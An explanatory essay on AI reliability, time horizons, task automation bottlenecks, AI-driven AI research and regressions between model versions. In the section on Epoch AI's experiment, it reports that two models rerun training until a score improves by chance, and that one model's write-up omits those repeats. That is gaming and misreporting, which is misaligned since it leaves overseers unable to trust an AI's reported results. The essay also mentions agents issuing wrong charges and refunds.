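METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. If 2% of the tasks are impossible because of an error in the instructions, even a perfect AI can't score 99%. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon, so they may be growing just as fast, even though nobody knows their present level.

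A firm may do better to test the AI on its own task than to extrapolate from METR's curve. But to be 95% sure that the AI fails less than once in a hundred attempts, the firm has to see about 300 successes in a row.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Zhao shows that the data do not support Ord's interpretation of Hamilton's result, which is that an AI becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. If Ord is right, a manager could worry less about an agent that has already worked for an hour.

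Suppose an AI faces two equally common kinds of task, with a half-life of ten hours on one and one hour on the other. It succeeds on 93% and 50% of one-hour tasks, or 72% overall. A constant failure rate fitted to that 72% would predict 4% success on ten-hour tasks, but the actual figure is 25% because the AI still completes half of the easier kind. The hourly failure rate therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant for each kind. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

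Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao finds no model whose risk clearly falls during a task, and some evidence that the risk rises for several of the strongest models. These findings hold only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as those of a short one.

Zhao tested that assumption on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with chains of simple calculations in which each result feeds into the next. When the task had 24 steps, the model got them all right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them right in only 573. The accuracy of a second model, gpt-oss-20b, fell even more, by about 32 percentage points on the first 48 steps of a 96-step task.

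The longer lists of numbers in the instructions accounted for most of the effect in the first model and about half in the second. A long task can therefore be harder from the start because there is more to read. These exercises are artificial, and nobody knows how far the effect carries over to METR's software tasks, but long instructions are common in office work.

Splitting the task seemed to solve the problem. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th result and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to the level of the short version. A firm could split a long report this way, but someone would have to make sure the first half is right before the AI starts on the second, which in the pricing example means paying for another $20 check.

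### Has reliability improved along with accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that a success rate leaves out much of what makes a system dependable. They borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and devised twelve metrics for them:

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
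| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change, or the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong (discrimination), and a score combining both |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

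Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and dropped the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. They ran each task five times, reworded it five ways, made tools fail a fifth of the time, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

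If an agent completes a task in a share p of its runs, the consistency of its outcomes on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The researchers average this score over all the tasks, so two agents with the same 70% success rate can have very different scores. An agent that always succeeds on seven tasks in ten and always fails on the other three scores 1, while one with a 70% chance of success on every task scores 0.16.

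Over the 24 months, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and tiny ones on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but many still did worse when a user reworded the same request. Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

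The weak gains in consistency are less worrying than they sound, because a model's consistency can fall when it improves. Suppose an old model never completes a task and a new one completes it in four runs out of five. Consistency falls from 1 to 0.36, although an employer would prefer the new model. This may partly explain why smaller models often scored as high as larger ones or higher. The overall score also includes the tests with broken tools and changed formats, on which most models were already near the maximum and had little room to improve.

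Poor discrimination is the more serious problem for employers, because they can skip most of the checking if an AI's confidence separates its good results from its bad ones. Suppose the AI from the pricing example, which succeeds 80% of the time, has low confidence on 25 of 100 tasks, including 18 of the 20 it fails. If a person does those 25 from scratch and nobody checks the others, the average cost is $50 per task, compared with $81 if someone checks everything. Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

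Reliability should be measured separately because even an AI that succeeds on 95% of attempts may fail when a request is reworded, and people may be unable to tell which 5% of its results are wrong. One objection is that a sufficiently capable AI will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only of a perfect AI, and that current ones are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The objection is slightly stronger than their reply suggests, because under their own formula an AI with a 95% success rate must have an average consistency of at least 0.81.

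They also accept that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time isn't much use. They expect human review to make up for a good deal of unreliability, which helps explain why coding assistants became popular while still making many mistakes.

Rabanser and colleagues cite earlier concern about capable but unreliable models. In a 2024 *Nature* article, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou and colleagues reported that larger models still failed at easy items. METR's results for Opus 4.6 suggest that the problem had shrunk but not disappeared by 2026. The model could do some tasks that take a person many hours, but it occasionally failed tasks that take minutes.

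Rabanser and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the leading companies have since released much stronger ones. Hong tested newer models at Epoch AI, but the results are only weak evidence about reliability, because a model can fall short of the standard for an employee either by being inconsistent or by being unable to do some of the tasks at all.

Pan and colleagues, who come from reliability engineering, build on the Princeton work. They want benchmarks to report how often an AI succeeds on all of its attempts, and they argue that a reliability figure means little without a definition of failure and a description of the conditions of use. They would count an unauthorised action as a failure even if the result is right. They would count it as a success when an AI recognises that it lacks the evidence to answer and hands the question to a person.

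### How often do people fail?

The pricing example has so far assumed that people never make mistakes. Suppose instead that the person makes a hidden mistake on one task in twenty, again at a cost of $1,000. Including those mistakes, the person's work costs $150 per task, and so does redoing a failure. The success rate the AI needs falls from 73% to 61%. A firm that expects AI to be perfect can therefore reject a system that would save it money.

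People seem to fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. METR took these figures from research on human reliability for its March note, but used them only as a rough guide for one of its curves. A person who fails once in 200 attempts would complete 100 simple steps without a mistake only 61% of the time. People usually manage longer jobs than that, so they must notice and correct many of their own mistakes.

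In METR's data, which cover longer tasks, skilled professionals succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of around 12 hours, as Ord notes in a 2025 paper. If their failure rate had been constant throughout each task, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord gives 6.25% because he halved the success rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it.) In Hamilton's analysis, k is 0.37 for people and about 0.6 for AI, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an AI would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

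People may do better on long tasks because they are better at repairing earlier mistakes. But METR's figures also combine stronger and weaker professionals. Like the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, this would make the failure rate appear to fall as tasks get longer, even if it were constant for each person.

Human motivation can greatly change the comparison. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimated that Claude Opus 4.5's success rate drops below that of METR's professionals only when tasks reach 444 billion minutes, more than 800,000 years. The post's author warned against taking the figure literally and pointed out that METR had not given its professionals strong incentives. If well-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude would fall behind them at 36 minutes.

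METR's professionals are therefore a poor stand-in for employees. Many of their failures were also less harmful than the AI failures an employer has most reason to fear. When someone gives up on a bug after three hours, the manager knows it isn't fixed and can give the job to someone else, but an AI may hand in a wrong answer that looks finished. In the pricing example, an AI that succeeded 80% of the time and flagged every failure would need no check and would cost $25 per task, compared with $81 for the AI whose failures someone has to find. A fair comparison of people and AI would count the failures each leaves unflagged as well as how often each succeeds.

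## Why can AI do most of a job's tasks and still not replace the worker?

The tasks AI can't do limit how much an employer gains from automating the rest. Suppose AI takes over everything in the paralegal's week except talking to clients and witnesses. It then covers five of the six tasks and 34 of the 40 hours, but the firm still needs a paralegal for the other six hours. However fast the AI works, that paralegal can handle at most 6.7 times as many cases as before (40 / 6).

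AI that can't do a whole job can still put most of the people who do it out of work. A firm with one paralegal would keep that person, perhaps part-time. A firm with seven would have 42 hours of client work left, about one person's week, and little for the other six to do unless it took on more cases.

### How much do the remaining hours matter?

If AI removes a share s of the hours a piece of work takes, and the rest takes as long as before,

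maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be sped up.

| Share of hours AI removes | Work gets done at most |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times as fast |
| 50% | 2 times as fast |
| 90% | 10 times as fast |
| 95% | 20 times as fast |
| 99% | 100 times as fast |

Raising the share of work AI can do from 0% to 50% doubles the pace, and so does raising it from 90% to 95%. A steady rise in that share therefore has little effect on output for a long time and a very large effect near the end.

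The formula assumes that the AI's work takes no time and needs no checking. If AI saves 90 hours of a 100-hour job, but checking its work takes a tenth of the time saved, the job still takes 19 hours, with 10 for the remaining work and 9 for checking. The work then goes 5.3 times as fast instead of 10 times as fast.

### When more of one task can make up for less of another

The law firm may be able to do more of one task and less of another. If AI can summarize every deposition at almost no cost, a lawyer might learn something from the summaries that would otherwise have required a call to a witness. Economists measure this flexibility by the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two tasks when their relative cost changes by 1%. If summaries become 10% cheaper relative to calls and the firm responds by using 5% more summaries per call, the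 elasticity is about 0.5.

An elasticity of 0 means the tasks come in fixed proportions, as in the table above. At 1 or more, enough summaries could make up for almost any shortage of calls. Between 0 and 1, each extra summary helps less than the one before.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the standard constant-elasticity formula to AI research. It works for any job made of many tasks:

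output = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here α is the share of the work AI can do, L is the number of people, and X is the amount of AI labour, counted in the number of people it would take to do the same work. The formula assumes that AI labour is plentiful enough for everyone to move to the tasks AI can't do. With σ = 0.5 it becomes much simpler:

output = 1 / (α²/X + (1−α)²/L)

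As the firm adds AI labour, α²/X shrinks towards zero, but (1−α)²/L stays the same. Output therefore approaches a ceiling that depends only on the number of people and the share of work AI can't do. These are the results as multiples of what the people would produce without AI:

| AI labour for each unit of human labour | AI can do 26% of the work | AI can do 90% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.80 | 11 |
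| 100 | 1.82 | 55 |
| Unlimited | 1.83 | 100 |

When AI can do only 26% of the work, raising AI labour from ten times the human labour to a hundred times adds almost nothing to output, because the remaining human tasks are the bottleneck. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 2, output would have no ceiling, and having a hundred times as much AI labour as human labour would multiply it by 35.

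For any elasticity σ below 1, the ceiling on output is L · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where L is the original output and α is the share of the work AI can do. Growth models usually set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, and Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's model of automation. At 0.61, the ceiling is about 2.2 times the original output when AI can do 26% of the work, and about 370 times when it can do 90%. With fixed proportions (σ = 0), the ceilings are 1.35 times and 10 times.

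We can't take the 370 literally, because the usual values come from studies of how whole economies substitute machinery for labour, which may have little relevance to summaries and phone calls. For AI research, estimates of how easily computing power can replace researchers' labour range from not at all to quite easily. Tadepalli allows for this uncertainty by testing values from 0 to 0.83. The uncertainty matters much more when AI can do most of a job than when it does a quarter of the work.

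### Work that is missing from the list

To apply either formula, we need to know what share of the work AI can do, but a list of tasks is an incomplete record of the work. O*NET's entry for research scientists in computing contains 15 tasks, and one of them, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore lists more than sixty tasks at leading AI companies, some as specific as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge.

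Even a task list this detailed leaves out part of what makes the work hard. An engineer may have to manage five projects at once, in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. AI might do well on every task in each project and still fail to detect that two projects depend on the same unfinished piece of software.

Much of the context a job requires is also in the worker's head. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Some of what Claude appears to do by itself in these records therefore depends on the user's knowledge, which an employer would lose by replacing the user.

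Somebody also has to answer for the result. If a missed deadline loses a case, the client will hold the lawyer responsible, so the lawyer has reason to keep a person tracking deadlines even after AI becomes better at it.

Automation also creates tasks. A firm that used to summarise 20 depositions and now summarises 200 needs someone to decide which summaries matter and what to do when two conflict. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that people's work should move towards specifying tasks, checking results and overseeing AI. They find support for this in experiments but very little so far in labour-market data. Other tasks may disappear. Epoch AI points out that researchers write memos to summarise their findings for one another, which AI systems might not need to do. So the share of work left to people can rise or fall even if AI gets no better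 or worse at the original tasks.

### Can AI take over AI research?

AI research is a good test case because if AI could do the research that improves AI, progress might speed up on paralegal work and every other job. In 2026, four groups measured how far this has gone, and their results seem to conflict.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff did the work in each category, and a separate Claude grader rated the category on Epoch AI's scale from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement.

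By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. It at least "collaborated" on more than 90%, and did none of it fully autonomously. "Leads" is level 4 on the scale, which means AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. This supervision is often more than a brief check, so some of the 26% is augmentation rather than substitution. AI has not removed 26% of the hours, and the 1.35 in the first table does not estimate how much faster Anthropic now works.

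The jump from under 1% in six months may also exaggerate how suddenly the work changed, because a task counts only once AI "leads" it, not while AI "collaborates" on it. If many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement on each would have been enough to produce the jump. The ratings also came from Anthropic's own model.

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating how fast the company's models were improving. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that the models were getting better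 at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace.

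Outsiders can't fully check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a discovery without human help. It asked two models to invent a technique for improving a language model after its main training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. That invention was published too late for either model to have seen it.

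GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's figure would have been 35%, but its method made training much slower. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, even though their own notes indicated that this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up left out the repeats. A person would therefore have to check everything, which would take up much of the time an automated researcher is supposed to save.

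A lack of ideas was only part of the problem, because newer models still couldn't fully match the human paper even though their training data probably included it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two strong but unpublished papers and asked each paper's human authors to grade the result. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders already had their own answers in mind. But they knew the problems far better than an ordinary reviewer would, and they considered neither rejection a close call.

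### Why all four results can be right

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of research work that Claude leads under supervision | 26% in August 2026 |
| METR | How fast Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks | About twice the earlier pace |
| Owen and Bye | How much of a human method's gain AI achieves alone | 15% at best |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Whether AI alone answers an open research question | Engineering complete, both results rejected |

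At Anthropic, people choose the questions, notice when a result looks wrong and decide what to try next. In the other two experiments, AI had to do all of that too. An agent that can do the engineering but chooses poor experiments is very useful in a team where people make those choices, but it fails when it has to work alone.

Suppose that AI now leads the work that used to fill 26 of every 100 hours of research, collaborates on another 64, and barely helps with the other 10. If it saves 80% of the time on the work it leads and half on the work where it collaborates (both figures are invented), people still spend 5.2 + 32 + 10 hours, or about 47. The staff work 2.1 times as fast, although AI completes no project alone. Most of the saving comes from the collaborative work, which isn't counted in the 26% that AI leads.

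But staff who work twice as fast don't double the pace of progress, because research also depends on other inputs, such as computing power for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project implies about eight times. Anthropic had suggested around forty times.

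On Redwood's guess, and assuming a simple power law, the invented staff above would speed up progress by about 1.4 times. That matches METR's lower estimate, which includes other developers, but is well below its central estimate of 1.8. To reach 1.8, the staff would have to work nearly four times as fast. AI may therefore save Anthropic's researchers far more time than in this invented example, labour may matter more to progress than Redwood thinks, or the true acceleration may be below METR's central estimate. The redacted evidence might help distinguish these explanations.

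The models differ as well. Epoch AI's main comparison used GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, while METR also had data on models Anthropic had not released. A few months of progress may explain some of the apparent conflict.

### Are the bottlenecks temporary?

A common reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI is learning to do the missing tasks too, such as choosing the next experiment. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal experiment in which Claude proposed the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Margondai and colleagues find that when AI does overtake experts on a well-defined test, it has usually gone from well below their level to at or above it within one or two years.

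Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. METR saw nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

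Tadepalli uses time horizons to estimate how quickly the human share of research might shrink. The estimate takes its distribution of task lengths from 96 tasks that METR timed, and weights each task by its hours. If AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Three doublings would reduce the human share from 74% to about 5%, which would take about 13 months at the pace METR has measured since 2023. If research requires its tasks in fixed proportions, the maximum speed-up would rise from 1.35 times to around 20 times.

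This is the strongest quantitative case that the bottlenecks will soon disappear, but its assumptions favour that conclusion. In METR's results, AI fails many tasks shorter than its horizon and completes some that are much longer. The 96 tasks are also not a representative sample of research, and they leave out most of the judgement that METR later found models were worse at than people.

Even on these assumptions, automating the missing tasks isn't enough, because there must also be enough AI labour. If computing power is fixed, more AI labour must come from running AI more efficiently. Tadepalli simulated whether AI research could keep accelerating without additional computing power or staff, a possibility known as a software-driven *intelligence explosion*. Research kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, AI took over human tasks fast enough, but efficiency improved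 too slowly. The human tasks were the sole obstacle in only 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the inputs are so uncertain.

There is better evidence that particular bottlenecks are temporary than there is for any date by which all of them will be gone. Researchers can watch AI get better at choosing experiments, but nobody can yet measure its progress on tasks that will appear only after it has taken over the present ones. The last few per cent of human work has such a large effect on the pace that a small mistake about what remains can make a forecast very wrong.

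### Is replacement the right thing to measure?

In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much more a person can achieve with AI than without it. They think the usual tests measure the wrong thing, because researchers typically consider a problem solved when AI working alone does better than a person working alone.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that benchmarks influence what researchers build. Tests of AI working alone encourage systems that replace people, which can push down wages, while systems that help people tend to make workers more productive and create new tasks for them. It is hard to say how much the tests matter. Employers would pay for AI that works without supervision even if no benchmark measured it, so better tests may change the direction of research less than Kulveit and colleagues hope.

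There is evidence that testing an AI on its own is a poor guide to how well it works with people. In research by Bansal and colleagues, making an AI as accurate as possible could make the team perform worse, because people found the AI harder to predict. Results also depend on how people use AI. In a study of creative work by Chen and Chan, non-experts came closer to expert quality when a language model commented on what they had written, but experts did worse when the model wrote the main content for them. Margondai and colleagues, discussing a review of 106 experiments, report that people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone. Most of those experiments used simpler systems than today's language models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

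Testing people and AI together is slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues propose cheap tests of the AI alone for basic screening, then tests in which another AI stands in for the human partner, and finally tests with real people for systems close to release. They admit that simulated partners don't get tired or make the full range of human errors, so tests with real people are still needed. They would also keep testing some systems alone, such as driverless cars, which have to be safe without human help.

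Forecasters have a good reason to keep measuring replacement. Epoch AI wants a direct measure of how much research AI can do because full automation could greatly speed up progress, and current forecasts rely on indirect measures such as computing power and time horizons. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that there is too little evidence to forecast the automation of AI research and recommends collecting more. Measuring only how well a researcher and an AI perform together would not provide that evidence. Suppose they complete 90 of 100 experiments correctly in January and again in December, but the researcher's time per experiment falls from five hours to half an hour. Their score stays the same even though the researcher can now run ten times as many experiments in the same number of hours.

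If testers separately reported how many hours the researcher spent on each acceptable result, an employer could see how much the AI helps, and a forecaster could see how close those hours are to zero. Kulveit and colleagues already include time and resources among their proposed measures of a team's performance.

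## Do newer models keep the abilities of older ones?

Newer AI models keep most of the abilities of older ones, but rarely all of them. In the most careful comparison, two updates that raised the average score of small open models also made them worse on roughly one test item in ten. In other comparisons, losses range from about 2% of items after a minor update to 28% after a major one. Some of the measured loss is noise, and some comes from changes in behaviour that a new prompt could reverse.

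### Counting what an update loses

People often say that today's AI is the worst you will ever use, and the business professor Ethan Mollick made "Assume This Is the Worst AI You Will Ever Use" one of four principles in his book *Co-Intelligence*. The blogger parmsam, in *Worst AI Principle*, reads it as advice to plan on the next version fixing today's weaknesses. That advice is more useful for tasks at which AI still fails than for tasks it already does well, which are the ones an employer is most likely to have handed over.

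Suppose an old model can do 800 of 1,000 tasks and its successor can do 850. The successor can do 110 tasks that the old model couldn't, but fails 60 that the old model could do. Those 60 are called negative flips, and the *negative flip rate* is their share of all tasks, here 6%. Yan and colleagues introduced this measure in 2021 for image classifiers, and *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) extended it to models that write text.

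You can't work out the rate from the two averages alone. The successor fails 150 tasks, so it could have lost anywhere from none to 150 of the 800 tasks its predecessor completed. If its failures were independent of the old model's, it would have lost about 120 (15% of 800).

Suppose a firm had handed over only the 800 tasks the old model got right. All 60 losses are among those tasks and none of the 110 gains are, so the firm's success rate drops from 100% to 92.5%. Some researchers therefore report negative flips as a share of what the old version got right, which gives 7.5% here instead of 6%.

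Some of the 60 losses may be due to chance rather than the update. If an unchanged model that succeeds 90% of the time on every task is run twice, 9% of tasks (0.9 × 0.1) would go from right to wrong and look like regressions, and another 9% would look like gains. The noise is smaller if failures are concentrated in certain tasks. The AI in the earlier example always succeeds on 85 tasks out of 100, half the time on ten and never on five, so only 2.5% of its tasks would go from right to wrong.

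Models differ widely in how consistently they answer the same question. For *EUREKA*, a Microsoft Research project, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran each model three times on the same questions with the randomness setting at zero. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave inconsistent results on 26% of a sample of 150 questions about images. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, three runs give mixed results with probability 3p(1 − p), which is three times the chance of a negative flip (right, then wrong) between two runs. Running Gemini again would therefore have produced negative flips on about 9% of the questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave the same results every time on two tests of written answers.

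A model's average score can stay stable even when its results on individual questions change. Across three runs, GPT-4 Turbo's results varied on 19% of geometry questions, but the standard error of its average score was less than two percentage points.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

The best-known claim that an update damaged a model comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. In the first version of the paper, the maths test used 500 numbers, all prime, and GPT-4 had to say whether each one was prime. Its accuracy fell sharply between March and June.

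Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that this test could not distinguish a decline in mathematical ability from a change in how the model guesses. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". With these numbers included, much of the drop disappeared. They argued that a model acquires its capabilities in the long first stage of training, which its maker doesn't repeat, while later fine-tuning changes how it behaves. A model may therefore still have an ability that the old prompt no longer brings out.

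Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what guessing would give, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March version of GPT-4 can't have been answering "prime" every time, or it would have scored 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor's results probably differ because they used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, which makes the test much harder.

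The revised figures still support the distinction between ability and behaviour. The June version stopped following the prompt's instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. Without that instruction, the two versions were only 9 points apart (59.6% and 51.0%), so most of the 33-point drop came from the missing steps. The ability probably survived, but to show that, someone would have to find a new instruction that restores the score.

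The distinction matters less to a firm whose software depends on the old behaviour. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the Columbia computer scientist Vishal Misra describes coming to trust a model's behaviour, only for it to change without warning and make the whole application malfunction. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker, but thought the lack of release notes might be more important (Willison, 2023).

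### Losses that noise can't explain

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, had five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 label online comments and discussions as toxic or harmless. They treated every pair of models as a possible update and compared each pair using four prompts and two collections of text, for a total of 80 combinations. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations, and 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Most of these changes were probably not noise, because in 63.8% of them the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeated runs.

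The falls in accuracy are harder to interpret. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments in one collection were toxic, so a program that labelled every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, better than any of the five models. One update raised accuracy on this collection by 11.8% but lowered it by 16.8% on the other collection, where 43% of the discussions were toxic. A model that had merely become less likely to label text as toxic would produce the same pattern.

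In a cleaner comparison from the same period, Balachandran and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B and its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, to list books that meet a condition, such as having a person's name in the title. The successor's lists were at least ten percentage points more complete on 12.1% of the queries and at least ten points less complete on 9.6%. Each model gave identical results whenever the researchers repeated a query, so random variation between runs did not cause these losses.

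Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, made the most direct attempt to separate losses from noise. The study ran 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro ten times each on two pairs of small open models. It used a method that clinical psychologists developed to judge whether a patient has really improved:

reliable change index = change in the item's success rate / standard error of the change

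Cacioli counted an item as changed if the index was above 1.96 or below −1.96. In practice, a difference of two correct answers in ten was enough. This is too lenient for questions that a model gets right half the time, because chance alone would produce a difference that large in about half of comparisons. But most changes were much larger. Among the items that changed between Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, the median shift was nine answers in ten.

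Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested the same two updates on the same benchmark, but with a different selection of 3,000 questions and a single run of each:

| Update | Runs per question | Change in average score | Questions that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 10 | +1.6 points | 10.3% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 1 | −0.6 points | 9.2% |
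| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 10 | +2.8 points | 12.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 1 | +2.1 points | 12.2% |

The totals are surprisingly close, given how unreliable a single run is for individual questions. When Cacioli compared the two methods on Llama, a quarter of the changes found in single runs were noise, and single runs missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed. These errors probably cancel out in the totals, so a single run may give a fair estimate of how many tasks an update has lost without reliably identifying which ones.

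Cacioli's figures are open to some doubt. For Llama, the paper gives two counts of questions that got worse, 206 and 270. For Qwen, the 254 losses did not exceed the number found when Cacioli shuffled the version labels at random. That may be a weak objection, because if the shuffling swaps all ten answers to a question at once, it turns losses into gains but leaves the number of changed questions the same.

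Across six benchmarks and five model updates, Sheng and Lu found that the new version failed on between 2.6% and 55.2% of what the old version had got right. The extremes partly reflect how good the models were to begin with. The lowest figure comes from school maths problems, on which Qwen 2.5 already did very well. The highest comes from a harder maths test, on which the old version of the French model Mistral had solved only 449 problems. Mistral's average score still rose by 1.8 points.

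### Judging search results with newer models

Those models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so testing them repeatedly takes little compute. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, October 2026) included commercial models released as recently as September. The task is to grade from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage of text is to a search query, and a model succeeds if it gives the same grade as a human assessor. The researchers used the same prompts to test successive versions in six model families.

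With a prompt that asks for a grade directly, the share of all passages that went from right to wrong was:

- 28.0% from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini;
- 22.6% from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3;
- 6.7% from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1;
- 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Yu and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of the old model's correct grades, but they fit the average scores only if they are shares of all passages. For Llama, 21.8% of passages went from wrong to right and 6.7% from right to wrong, a net gain of about 15 points, which matches the rise in its average. GPT-4o Mini had graded fewer than 60% of passages correctly, so if the percentages are shares of all passages, its successor misgraded nearly half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly.

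GPT-5 Mini may have judged relevance nearly as well as before, despite the apparent collapse. The correlation between its grades and the human ones fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 on one set of queries and from 0.55 to 0.54 on the other. For Qwen, the correlation rose. A model that puts the passages in much the same order but marks many of them one grade lower will match far fewer human grades. If that happened here, a firm could recover much of the loss by moving the boundaries between grades.

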